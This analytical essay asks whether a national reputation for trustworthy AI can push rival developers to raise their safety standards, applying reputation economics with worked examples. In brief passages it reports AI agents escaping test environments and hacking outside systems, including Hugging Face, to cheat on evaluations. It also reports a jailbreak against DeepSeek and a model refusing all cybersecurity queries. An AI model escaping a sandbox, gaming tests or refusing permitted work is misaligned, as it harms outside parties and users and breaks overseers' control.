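# Can a National Reputation for Trustworthy AI Create Competitive Incentives to Raise Safety Standards?

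## The claim and what it assumes

A national reputation is what buyers expect of a product because of the country it comes from, before they know the maker. Swiss watches and German cars have one. Some governments and policy analysts hope a country can gain a similar reputation for safe artificial intelligence (AI). They think that country would win customers from developers elsewhere, who would then raise their own safety standards to win them back. National reputations already exist in AI, and some are negative. For example, a European procurement officer is acting on a national reputation if they hesitate over a Chinese language model without having looked at the company behind it.

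If the argument is right, competition makes AI safer. Much of the writing on competition in AI predicts the opposite because of race dynamics, the pressure on AI developers or states to cut safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes developers and states that build and release systems quickly for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains why companies find it hard to stop: when one cuts its safety spending, the others match the cut to keep their place, and all of them end up spending less than they would like, in roughly the same order as before. States reason in the same way. In September 2026, President Trump cited China as one reason not to slow AI development over safety fears, saying, "Whoever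 wins AI wins." According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), even Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, who had called for a slower pace that same week, held that the United States could slow down only to the extent that China would not catch up.

In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, told a US House committee that the United States could make safety "a differentiator for our AI industry", as it had been for the country's early aviation, automotive and pharmaceutical industries. In his account, government standards and testing made those industries' products safer, safer products won consumers' trust, and that trust made American firms market leaders. He also warned that a major AI accident in the United States could dissolve its lead, much as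 nuclear accidents set back nuclear power. Matheny gave no figures for any of the three industries, so the historical analogy still needs checking.

The fullest recent version of the claim is Vinh Nguyen's *Assuring Intelligence*, a 2026 paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. It argues that independent validation, incident reporting and authentication standards, which Nguyen groups under the word "assurance", are a source of market power. Nguyen expects the first country to build a credible system of assurance to set global standards and command higher prices, even if its models are not the most advanced. He thinks the United States has about three years to do this, because large buyers are now choosing the suppliers they will depend on for a generation. Governments also make this claim about themselves. Yang notes in *Transnational AI Ethics* that Singapore's AI strategy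 treats international partnership as important for keeping the country's position as a "trusted hub".

In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, written for the Stimson Center, another US think tank, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) make a narrower argument, mostly about adoption at home. They argue that workers and consumers who doubt AI will resist it, so wide use requires rigorous testing and transparent governance. They cite the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an opinion survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. The comparison is a poor fit for their remedy, because they attribute Chinese trust to decades in which technology visibly improved daily life. That explanation doesn't involve outside testing, so public trust can evidently grow without it.

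### Five links

Whichever version one takes, a national reputation raises standards among rivals only if five things hold at once:

1. Buyers value safety enough for it to sway a purchase.
2. Buyers can tell which systems are safe.
3. Buyers credit the country as well as the company.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of being safe.
5. Rivals respond by raising their own standards, and do not compete on price or speed instead.

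The gain in question is a safety premium, the higher price or extra sales a producer gets because buyers believe its product is safer. This premium depends on buyers choosing one producer over another. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Claudia Wilson (2024) compares AI with aircraft and food, arguing that people buy plane tickets because they expect planes to stay in the air, and that demand would fall if the industry stopped testing. Her comparison gives every manufacturer a good reason to test, but it does not explain why an airline would pick an American plane over a European one.

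Buyers say they want assurance, but they may not pay for it. In September 2026, Nguyen reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that leaders from government, Wall Street, technology and other fields had said at the Council's own events that they considered assurance a competitive advantage for American AI.

### When buyers cannot tell what is safe

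Economists classify products by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers learn the quality of an experience good only by using it. A coding assistant is largely an experience good, since the customer runs the code and sees whether it works. A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, credit the idea to Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who added it to Phillip Nelson's earlier classification in 1973. Car repair is the usual example. The mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, but the owner still does not know whether the part needed replacing. A bank that buys an AI system to screen loan applicants is in much the same position, because it sees which borrowers default but never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Protection against rare disasters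 is even harder to judge, because customers learn very little from a year without a disaster about how close one came.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example is used cars, the bad ones of which are called "lemons". Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and that a buyer values the same car at one and a half times as much. If buyers have enough money, every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all the cars have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average quality of the cars on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1. Lowering the price does not help, because the better of the remaining cars then leave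 the market. In general, at a price *p* of up to 2, the average quality is *p*/2, which is worth only 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so no car is sold at any price.

In the AI version of this argument, expensive safety work takes the place of good cars. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company that pays for safety teams and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own system to find flaws) cannot charge more for them, because careless competitors use the same marketing language and buyers discount everyone's claims alike. In a survey it cites of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more information is not an easy solution, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses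 reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a company that keeps quiet avoids that risk.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave in such a market. Its 330 participants faced three kinds of decision: whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, of which three, six or nine were lemons. Without labels, people used the AI too little when there were few lemons and too much when there were many, whereas Akerlof's theory predicts that they would abandon the bad market. A label showing each system's test accuracy improved their choices enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, even though a third of the lemons also scored well on accuracy.

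Even participants with full information, who could identify the good systems, handed over only about 58% of their decisions, though those systems were right nine times in ten. Erlei and colleagues held prices fixed, so the experiment could not show whether an honest seller would have earned more. It does suggest that a rough label can undo much of the damage, and that some buyers will hold back even when they know the product is good.

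### From company to country, and from country to rivals

Even if buyers can recognize a safe system, they may credit only the company that made it. Nguyen, who wants an American advantage, writes that premiums come "not from brand but from buyer requirements", by which he means government procurement rules, insurers' standards and boards' fear of liability. But French and Korean developers can meet these requirements as well as American developers can, and would then earn the same premium. Only the body that issues the certificate remains national. Nguyen's example of China fits this reading. He argues that Chinese state approval speeds up sales inside China, but that procurement officers in Europe cannot justify spending money based on a certificate their stakeholders do not recognize.

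Where buyers do judge by origin, a company gains less from raising its own standards as buyers rely more on its country's reputation. Akerlof had already described the general problem. When buyers judge by a group's average quality, the return on good quality goes mainly to the group and only a little to the seller who provided it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this point to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Customers observe the reputation of an industry or a firm more readily than the quality of a single product, so a company that takes fewer precautions can free ride, which means benefiting from a shared reputation that its competitors' higher standards uphold.

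Wilson estimated that a high-quality set of tests before release would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million that Google spent to train its Gemini model. Those figures are from 2024, and testing is the cheap part of safety. Acting on the results can cost much more if it delays the release or makes the product less capable. Matthew Ferren recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, was criticized for declining all queries about cybersecurity and redirecting users to less capable models. Customers who needed those answers would see the safeguard as a defect.

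The remaining question is how rivals respond, and China is the obvious test. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, finds leading Chinese companies taking safety more seriously. Safety reports had been rare. An analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to September 2026 found that the developer had published one for only 3.6% of them. Since then Tencent has issued an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes independent evaluations of severe risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company, and DeepSeek has commissioned an outside party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Thorbecke attributes the pressure for these improvements to the debate abroad, planned Chinese legislation and the ruling party's wish to stay in control, and does not include lost customers among the causes.

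Nguyen's forecast gives a reason to doubt that they soon will. He expects the market to split, with Chinese systems selling where price matters most and independently validated systems selling at higher prices to hospitals, banks, infrastructure operators and democratic governments. He offers this as a reply to critics who say that assurance would handicap American firms. It is a fair reply, but it weakens the hope that standards will spread, because a developer that does good business with customers who buy on price has little commercial reason to become safer.

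### Three things called "trustworthy"

People who call an AI system trustworthy may mean any of three things. The first is ordinary reliability, such as giving correct medical information and writing code that works. The second is data security and political alignment, which covers who can read the customer's data, whose political line the model repeats, and whether a foreign government can cut off the service. The third is the prevention of severe harm, such as help with a large cyberattack or the loss of human control over a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar division in listing what developers must prevent: harmful failures, weaponization by malicious parties, and theft of or tampering with sensitive data.

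The distinction matters because buyers do not have the same stake in all three. A hospital suffers directly if a system is unreliable or leaks its records. But much severe harm is external harm, meaning it falls on people other than the buyer and seller, and neither has a market reason to prevent it. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their test environments and hacked outside systems to cheat on the tests, as Nguyen described in September. The organizations they hacked were not parties to any sale. A safety premium might therefore reward a country well for AI that is reliable and keeps data private, but very little for preventing disasters.

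A country can also be strong in one of these respects and weak in the others. According to Klaassen and McDonald, 260 Chinese hospitals use DeepSeek, which suggests many professionals find it reliable enough for daily work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's most secure model with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. The model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested, and it repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as they did. Jake Sotiriadis, a former US intelligence officer, quotes these results in the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). The center is part of a rival government, but that alone can't explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

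A U.S. attempt to prevent severe harm damaged the country's reputation as a dependable supplier. In June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. According to Ferren, the government worried that unauthorized parties had gained access to restricted models and that users could, in limited cases, bypass the safeguards on public ones. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models everywhere. They were unavailable for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Within days of the order, the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a near-frontier model that anyone could download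 and run, and Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48%. Buyers who feared losing access to American models had reason to prefer the Chinese one, regardless of its safeguards.

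## How a reputation for safety can repay its cost

Safety costs a company money now, while a reputation for safety brings in money later, if at all. A country's reputation depends on what its companies do, and therefore on whether they find a good reputation worth keeping. Economists usually explain this with the repeat-sale argument: a seller stays honest only if the profit it expects from future sales exceeds the one-time gain from cutting quality. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked this out for experience goods, and Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the price needed to sustain each level of quality.

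Klein and Leffler's main result is that the threat of losing customers keeps a seller honest only if the price of a good product stays above what it costs to make. This holds even under their very favorable assumption that every buyer hears at once about a seller who cheats and never buys from it again. If competition has driven the price down to cost, an honest seller makes no profit on its future sales. It loses nothing when buyers leave, so it may as well cheat, and buyers who understand this will pay only for a poor product. Klein and Leffler compare the extra above cost to "protection money", which buyers pay so that the seller has something to lose.

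### How large the margin must be

Suppose a safe product costs c_H to make and an unsafe one costs c_L. Buyers cannot tell them apart when they buy, so they pay the same price *p* for either. If the seller cheats, there is a chance *q* in each period that buyers find out, and then they all leave for good. The interest rate is *r* per period. The seller's choice works out as follows:

1. Making the unsafe product for one period saves c_H − c_L.
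2. An honest seller earns *p* − c_H in every later period. At interest rate *r*, that stream of profit is worth (*p* − c_H)/*r* today.
3. A seller who cheats loses the stream with chance *q*, so its expected loss is *q*(*p* − c_H)/*r*.

Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving. Rearranging gives the lowest price that keeps the seller honest:

*p* ≥ c_H + (*r*/*q*)(c_H − c_L)

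If cheating for one period is unprofitable, so is cheating for longer, because the seller faces the same choice each period. Shapiro (1980) derived the same formula differently in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the working-paper version of his article. He gave safety features as his example of a quality that buyers struggle to detect even after purchase.

Say the safe product costs 100 to make, the unsafe one costs 80, and the interest rate is 10% per period. Buyers value safety at 50, so if the unsafe product sells for 80, they would pay up to 130 for one they trusted to be safe.

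| Chance of discovery per period (*q*) | Margin over cost | Lowest honest price | Would buyers pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 102 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 20 | 120 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 200 | 300 | No |

Buyers would pay up to 50 extra for safety, which costs the seller 20. The safety premium has to cover more than that cost, because the seller also needs some of the remaining 30 as a reason to stay honest. The 30 is enough only if *q*, the chance of discovery, is above about 0.067, or one in 15. Below that, no price is both high enough for the seller and low enough for buyers, so sellers make only the unsafe product, even though safety is worth more to buyers than it costs.

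Slow detection has a similar effect. If buyers always find out, but only after ten periods, the seller keeps its savings for all ten. By Shapiro's formula for delays, the margin must then be about 32, which is again more than buyers would pay. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro 1982) had already shown that this lag weakens reputation in general, since sellers who set their quality permanently choose a lower level than they would if buyers were fully informed.

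Frequent purchases can help, because a customer who buys every month can punish a seller sooner than one who buys every ten years. Many AI customers pay by the month or by use. However, frequent purchases help only with faults that show up within a purchase or two. If a fault comes to light about once in ten years, counting in months instead of years divides both *r* and *q* by about twelve, so their ratio stays the same.

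Shapiro found that a legal minimum standard makes honesty cheaper. It raises the cost of the worst product that a cheat can sell, so cheating saves less money. If a law raised c_L from 80 to 90, the margin at *q* = 0.1 would fall from 20 to 10. Safety rules can therefore support a safety reputation if regulators catch the violations that buyers miss.

A price high enough to reward honest sellers does not guarantee honesty, because buyers also have to expect it. *A Model of Trust in Quality and North-South Trade* (Rasmusen, 2016) shows that the same costs and technology can lead to two outcomes. In the optimistic one, buyers expect good products and pay more for them, and sellers keep quality high to protect that income. In the pessimistic one, buyers expect poor products and won't pay more, so sellers have no reason to make good ones. Buyers would dismiss a single seller's good products as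 a fluke. Two countries with equally capable companies could therefore have opposite reputations. A company can try to escape a bad reputation by selling good products cheaply for a while, but this works only if buyers take it as a sign that future products will be good too. Rasmusen attributes a country's level of trust to culture or history and sees no easy way to change it, which makes Nguyen's three-year timetable for the United States seem short.

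### Which AI failures a reputation guards against

AI systems produce both frequent failures that buyers can trace to the seller and failures that are rare, hidden or slow to appear. The formula implies that reputation protects buyers well against the first kind and poorly against the second.

A chatbot that insults customers is easy to notice and trace. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures in products built on language models, found that damage to reputation was the main harm to the organizations deploying them, accounting for almost 90% of incidents. In about a fifth of those cases the consequences were severe, and the organization often took the system offline, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay. The collection covers only failures that became public, so it provides little evidence of how often failures go unnoticed. The organization harmed is often a customer of the model's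 developer, but the harm can still put pressure on the developer. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), business customers bear the costs of unsafe AI, so a developer can charge them higher fees for safer AI.

Companies know that flawed AI can damage their reputations. Microsoft warned investors of possible "brand or reputational harm" from it in a 2018 filing, reproduced in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). But a warning to investors protects a company from lawsuits whether or not the company changes its products.

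Wrongly rejected loan applicants are much harder for a bank to notice, because loan screening is a credence good, so *q* can be close to zero even if the system makes such mistakes every day. Public records do not make up for this. The AI Incident Database, the subject of *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), documents hundreds of AI failures, but its editors collect them from the news. If no journalist hears about a fault, the developer will lose business over it only if its own customers notice.

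Some failures are easy to notice but hard to trace. In one of the test escapes of summer 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees were unaware of the break-in for several days. Hugging Face disclosed it first, and OpenAI said the following week that its models were responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). A less forthcoming developer might have kept quiet, and its reputation would then have depended on how well outsiders could trace the attack. The models were also unreleased, so no customer could have discovered the problem by using them.

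Reputation does least to deter carelessness when disasters are rare. If an unsafe system causes a disaster in one year out of 100, and no outside test exposes the flaw first, *q* is 0.01 and the margin must be 200, twice what the safe product costs to make. The margin must be higher still if buyers can't tell bad luck from carelessness, as may happen, because careful companies sometimes have accidents too. For example, if buyers have a one in ten chance per period of abandoning an unsafe seller, a one in 20 chance of abandoning a safe one by mistake raises the margin needed from 20 to 60, because honesty protects the seller less and its future profits are less certain.

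A company can also lose only so much from a damaged reputation, because the worst its buyers can do is all leave, however much damage its product causes. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that in its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic listed "reputational harm" among the possible results if its models develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A catastrophe of that kind might leave no customers to punish the company.

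### Whether buyers remember and sellers last

The example so far assumes that buyers who discover cheating never return. Klein and Leffler note that the margin must be higher if buyers forget. If buyers return after two periods, a seller who cheats risks only two periods' profit, so the required margin rises from 2 to about 11.5 even when discovery is certain. Honesty is then affordable only when *q* is above about 0.38, compared with 0.067 before.

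It is unclear how long AI buyers remember an incident. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of competing AI providers, assumes that an incident loses half its weight in about two rounds. The auction site eBay, where buyers can see a seller's past ratings, provides better evidence. The theory in Cabral and Hortaçsu's *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* predicts that a seller's first negative rating lowers its sales and prices, and that the seller then makes less effort and collects more bad ratings. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2010) reports that, in the eBay data, sellers with negative ratings did become more likely to receive further ones and to leave the site. A damaged reputation can therefore make a seller perform worse, because the seller has less reputation left to protect.

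Sellers who leave eBay may also come back under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies this problem in markets for AI agents, where an operator can discard an identity with a bad reputation and build a new one at limited cost. It finds that a stronger reputation does not necessarily discipline operators more. A leading developer can't easily change its name without losing the customers who trust it, but a small company selling an application built on someone else's model has much less to lose.

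Sellers also have to expect to stay in business. If everyone knows when a company will close, it has no reason to be honest in its last period, and buyers will pay only for the poor product. The period before then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. Klein and Leffler point out that this does not happen if the closing date is uncertain. But the risk of closing still raises the cost of honesty. With a 20% chance of going out of business each period, the margin in the example at *q* = 0.1 rises from 20 to 75.

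Growth has the opposite effect. If an honest company's profits grow by 5% per period, the margin falls from 20 to about 9.5, because the company has more future income to lose. An established AI developer with rising sales therefore has a strong reason to protect its reputation, while one that is running out of money has very little.

Klein and Leffler also argue that a company has more to lose from cheating if it has spent money that it cannot recover by leaving the market. Training a model is such an expense, and a developer that charges enough to recover it already earns a margin over its running costs. Data centers protect buyers less, because a failed developer could rent them out to someone else. But the argument weakens if a company that cheats can expand its sales cheaply. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at an interest rate of 5%, reputation can work as long as cheating would not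 increase output more than 20-fold. They give money as an example of a product that fails this test, since it costs almost nothing to print. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, though an AI company that runs its models for customers needs enough computing power to serve them.

### When the product keeps changing

A product's record of safe use means little once the product is no longer on sale. AI developers often release several models a year, and a new model may have abilities and faults that the old one lacked. If buyers judged each model without considering the developer's earlier ones, a developer that replaced its model every two periods would never risk more than two periods' profit. The effect would be at least as bad as if buyers forgot after two periods. A fault that was slow to appear might not be discovered until after the model had been retired.

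In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's theory, a product keeps its quality until a new one replaces it, and the new product's quality depends on how much the company is investing at the time. When products are replaced faster, customers benefit from investment sooner. But what buyers learned from the old products also goes out of date sooner, so they judge the company mostly by what they believe it is doing now.

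Whether companies keep investing depends on how buyers learn about their products. If buyers learn from successes that only a good product can achieve, companies stop investing once they replace products fast enough. If buyers learn from breakdowns that only a bad product suffers, a company with a good reputation can still have reason to invest, because a single breakdown would destroy that reputation, while a company with a bad reputation gives up. Buyers learn about AI safety largely from breakdowns, so fast releases need not destroy the incentive. But this result is fragile, because when replacement is fast there is always another possible outcome in which buyers expect no effort and companies make none. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also find that adding frequent good news can remove the incentive altogether, because a company that can soon win back its reputation has less to fear from a breakdown.

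Defenders of reputation can reply that buyers judge the company as well as the model. Klein and Leffler make a similar point about companies that sell many products. If customers who receive one bad product stop buying the whole range, the company puts all those sales at risk whenever it sells a bad product. A developer could likewise lose the sales of its next five models because of a dangerous fault in one. Frequent releases would then be less of a problem, and might even help, because each one gives buyers another chance to see how the developer works.

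This reply is convincing when the causes of safety stay the same from one model to the next. A developer that tests thoroughly, fixes what it finds and delays a launch when necessary will probably do the same next time, and its record is evidence of those habits. That record is weaker evidence about dangers that appear only in more capable systems. A hospital that has used a developer's last five models without trouble has good reason to expect accurate medical summaries from the sixth, but it has learned very little about whether the sixth could help someone carry out a cyberattack when none of the earlier models could.

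## How companies come to share their country's reputation

A company that has never sold abroad has no record with foreign buyers, so they often judge it by its home country. *Export Industry Policy and Reputational Comparative Advantage* (Chisik, 2001) cites psychological research suggesting that people faced with a lot of complicated product information may use the country of origin as a shortcut and ignore the rest. The shortcut makes sense if companies from one country tend to be alike, for instance because they obey the same laws and hire from the same universities. When buyers use it, those companies share a collective reputation, so each one's conduct affects what buyers expect of the others.

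McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, divide experience goods by whether buyers can tell who made them. Someone who dislikes a Bic pen can avoid Bic, but someone who dislikes a French brie usually doesn't know which farm produced it, and so thinks a little less of French brie in general. The threat of losing customers therefore gives the pen maker a stronger reason to maintain quality than it gives the farm, which shares its lost sales with all the others.

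### Why a shared reputation invites free riding

Suppose a country has *n* companies of equal size, and each can make its product safer at a cost of 2 per unit. The upgrade is worth 10 per unit to buyers, but they see only the average quality of the country's products. If one company upgrades, the average rises by 10/*n*, and so does the price buyers pay every company. Upgrading alone is therefore profitable only if *n* is below 5. With ten companies, the one that upgrades would spend 2 per unit to gain 1, while the other nine would each gain 1 without spending anything. None of them upgrades, although each would be better off by 8 per unit if they all did.

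McQuade and colleagues prove a more general version, in which companies can choose any level of quality. In a country with *n* companies, each improves its product only until the next improvement costs 1/*n* of what it is worth to buyers. If costs rise with the square of quality, each of ten companies chooses a tenth of the quality that a single company would. Countries with more exporters therefore sell worse products at lower prices. A company with 60% of its country's sales recovers 60% of the value of an upgrade, so in the example it would earn 6 by spending 2. The smaller a company's share of sales, the more reason it has to free ride on the country's reputation rather than protect it.

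### How one bad episode can last

A group's past also affects its current members. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) shows that newcomers can suffer for the misconduct of earlier members long after those members have left. Its main example is corruption, but the reasoning also fits companies that sell unsafe products. The reasoning depends on buyers seeing each company's record imperfectly. A company would gain nothing by behaving well if buyers saw none of its record, and buyers could ignore the group's reputation if they saw all of it.

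Tirole (1993), the working-paper version, assumes that some members of a group are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who behave well only when it benefits them. Suppose that 30 of 100 companies are honest, 10 always cheat and 60 are opportunists, and that buyers detect half of the cheats. In good times the opportunists behave well, so 95 companies have clean records and 90 of those deserve them. A buyer can therefore be about 95% confident in a company with a clean record.

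Now suppose an unusual temptation leads all the opportunists to cheat once. They then have less reputation to protect, so they keep cheating. Only 65 companies now have a clean record, and 35 of them are cheats whom buyers have not caught. Buyers' confidence in a company with a clean record falls to 46%.

New companies have clean records, but buyers cannot tell them from old ones whose cheating went unnoticed. Suppose a tenth of companies are replaced by new ones each period, and buyers want to be 80% sure before they pay for a good product. Even if every new opportunist behaved well, buyers would wait nine or ten periods. A newcomer that cannot wait that long will cheat too, which leaves the next newcomers in the same position, and the distrust may never end. A short crackdown does not help, because newcomers still expect buyers to distrust them long after it ends.

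Colombia's garment industry may have fallen into this trap. Chisik recounts that it was growing fast in the early 1970s when one company accepted an order for 50,000 men's suits that it could not make properly. The suits damaged the American importer's reputation so badly that other importers of good clothing became wary of anything sewn in Colombia. Colombian companies then had less to gain from quality and turned to cheaper markets, so their clothing came to match its bad reputation. This is only one case, with no comparison to show what would have happened otherwise.

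A group can protect its reputation by expelling members who cheat. In Tirole's example, the buyer of a faulty car doesn't know which worker was careless, but the car maker can find out and fire that worker. A country could do something similar if its regulator can discover which companies cut corners and stop them from exporting.

### High and low national reputations

A country can also be stuck with a poor reputation without any scandal. Cagé and Rouzet (2014), in *Improving “National Brands”*, explain this by looking at which companies choose to export. In their model each company's quality is fixed. Buyers who know nothing about a new exporter pay what they expect of its country. As the company goes on selling, more of them learn its true quality and pay for that instead. If a share *ρ* of buyers are informed, the average price is:

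*ρ* × (the company's quality) + (1 − *ρ*) × (the national reputation)

A country's reputation gradually follows the average quality of its exports, so companies' decisions to enter or leave the market feed back into that reputation.

Suppose that quality is measured by what informed buyers would pay, and that a unit costs 50 plus half its quality to make. A product is then worth making if its quality is above 100. Suppose also that the national reputation is 80, that all buyers learn a company's quality after its first sale, and that each company has a 70% chance of surviving from one period to the next. A company can then expect about 2.3 more sales after its first.

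| Company's quality | Cost per unit | Profit on first sale | Profit on each later sale | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 5 | −25 | Sells once, then leaves |
| 90 | 95 | −15 | −5 | Stays out |
| 120 | 110 | −30 | 10 | Stays out |
| 160 | 130 | −50 | 30 | Enters and stays |

The company of quality 120 makes a product worth more than it costs, but it stays out because it would lose 30 on its first sale and could expect to earn back only about 23. An outstanding company loses even more at first, but its later profits make up for it. Poor companies can make a quick profit because nobody knows them yet. With these numbers, every company with a quality between 60 and 130 stays out. Cagé and Rouzet call this a low-quality equilibrium. The exporters are a mixture of the worst and the best, and their average quality is low, as buyers expected.

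If the reputation were 110 instead, the company of quality 120 would break even on its first sale and profit from every later one. All companies of quality above 100 would then export, which is the high-quality equilibrium. Low-quality companies would still enter, and the one of quality 50 would now make 35 on its first sale, but they would leave once buyers learned about them.

The same country's reputation can settle at either a low or a high level. In one of Cagé and Rouzet's numerical examples, these levels are 1.90 and 2.48, with a tipping point at 2.23. A publicity campaign that lifts the reputation from 1.90 to 2.10 has no lasting effect, because buyers soon find that the products are worse than the campaign suggested. A campaign that lifts it above 2.23 attracts enough good companies to make the new reputation accurate. Similarly, a scandal that lowers the reputation from 2.48 by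 a little over 10% takes it past the tipping point and can leave the country at the low level. A government that advertises its AI industry as trustworthy is therefore wasting its money unless the campaign lifts the reputation above the tipping point or the products also improve.

### What subsidies and minimum standards do

An export subsidy has opposite effects in the two equilibria. In the low equilibrium, a subsidy of 4 per sale would be enough to bring in the company of quality 120, which would lose 26 at first and then expect to earn about 33. The subsidy also attracts a few more poor companies, but they leave after one sale while the good ones stay, so average quality normally rises. In the high equilibrium, the good companies already export, so the subsidy mostly keeps poor ones from leaving. A company of quality 95, for example, loses 2.5 on each sale once buyers know its quality,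 but with the subsidy it would make 1.5 and stay. Average quality falls as a result, and the country loses more than it gains.

Limiting the subsidy to new exporters makes matters worse, because they are the most likely to be planning to sell once and disappear. Cagé and Rouzet find it better to charge new exporters, as an expensive export license would, and to reward those that last. In Chisik's model, a general production subsidy does nothing for a country's reputation, since good and poor companies receive the same amount. Public spending on research and training helps because it makes high quality cheaper. For AI, that would favor funding safety research and testing tools over general support for AI exporters.

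A minimum standard works more directly. In the low equilibrium, a standard of 100 would keep out the companies that sell poor products once and leave. The reputation would rise, companies in the middle would start to export, and the best would earn more on their first sales. In the high equilibrium, the standard has less effect because it only removes the companies that sell once and leave. Since the exporting country also counts the profits of the companies it bars, it may prefer a lower standard than is best for the world. If a government cannot afford the inspections needed to enforce a high standard, Cagé and Rouzet suggest combining a lower one with subsidies. They cite Japan after the Second World War as a country that used strict quality rules to escape a reputation for cheap, poor goods.

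Standards also deal with free riding. If a rule makes all ten companies in the earlier example upgrade, each can gain up to 8. The US Congress tried something like this in 1891. Worried about the reputation of American meat abroad, it sent inspectors to every slaughterhouse preparing meat for export. McQuade and colleagues show that when one country sets a minimum standard for its exports, its exporters sell more and earn more, while exporters elsewhere lose sales and profits. Buyers gain no matter which country's product they buy. These results hold as long as the standard is no higher than the quality a company would choose if it were its country's only exporter.

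This is good news for a country that wants to profit from safety, but it weakens the idea that rivals will then become safer. In the model, quality in the other countries does not change. A foreign company still recovers only 1/*n* of the value of an upgrade, so it accepts a lower price and sells less. Any rise in standards abroad would therefore have to come from governments, which have a better reason to respond because they could also raise their exporters' profits by setting a standard.

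Chisik's theory of "reputational comparative advantage" describes another way that rivals can respond. Two identical countries can acquire different reputations that turn out to be accurate, and then specialize. In Chisik's example, buyers expect better quality from Switzerland than from Ireland, so the Swiss make watches, where high quality is expensive and worth a lot, and the Irish make linen, where it matters less. This can happen even if the Irish have a small technological advantage in watches, which supports Nguyen's claim that the country with the best assurance can lead without the most advanced models. But the Irish leave watches to the Swiss instead of making better ones, much as Nguyen expects Chinese developers to leave hospitals and banks to others and sell where price matters most.

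### When a shared name strengthens incentives

Sharing a name does not always make companies careless. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) compares two companies that sell under their own names with two that share one. Only some companies are competent, meaning they can make a good product if they invest in it. Buyers see only the two most recent results.

Suppose that 90% of companies are competent, that a competent company succeeds 99% of the time when it invests, and that no company succeeds otherwise. For a company with its own name, one success proves competence. Buyers then put a failure in the next period down to bad luck, so the company is tempted to stop investing. If two companies share a name, a success proves only that at least one of them is competent. If a second success follows, buyers are 97% confident that the company they are dealing with is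 competent, but if a failure follows, they are only 58% confident. The shared reputation can never become so good that either company can safely stop investing.

But each company also has the usual temptation to free ride on the other's future efforts. A shared name therefore tends to work better than separate names when companies care mostly about the near future, although with two companies it can work better however patient they are if competent companies almost always succeed. The advantage shrinks as more companies join.

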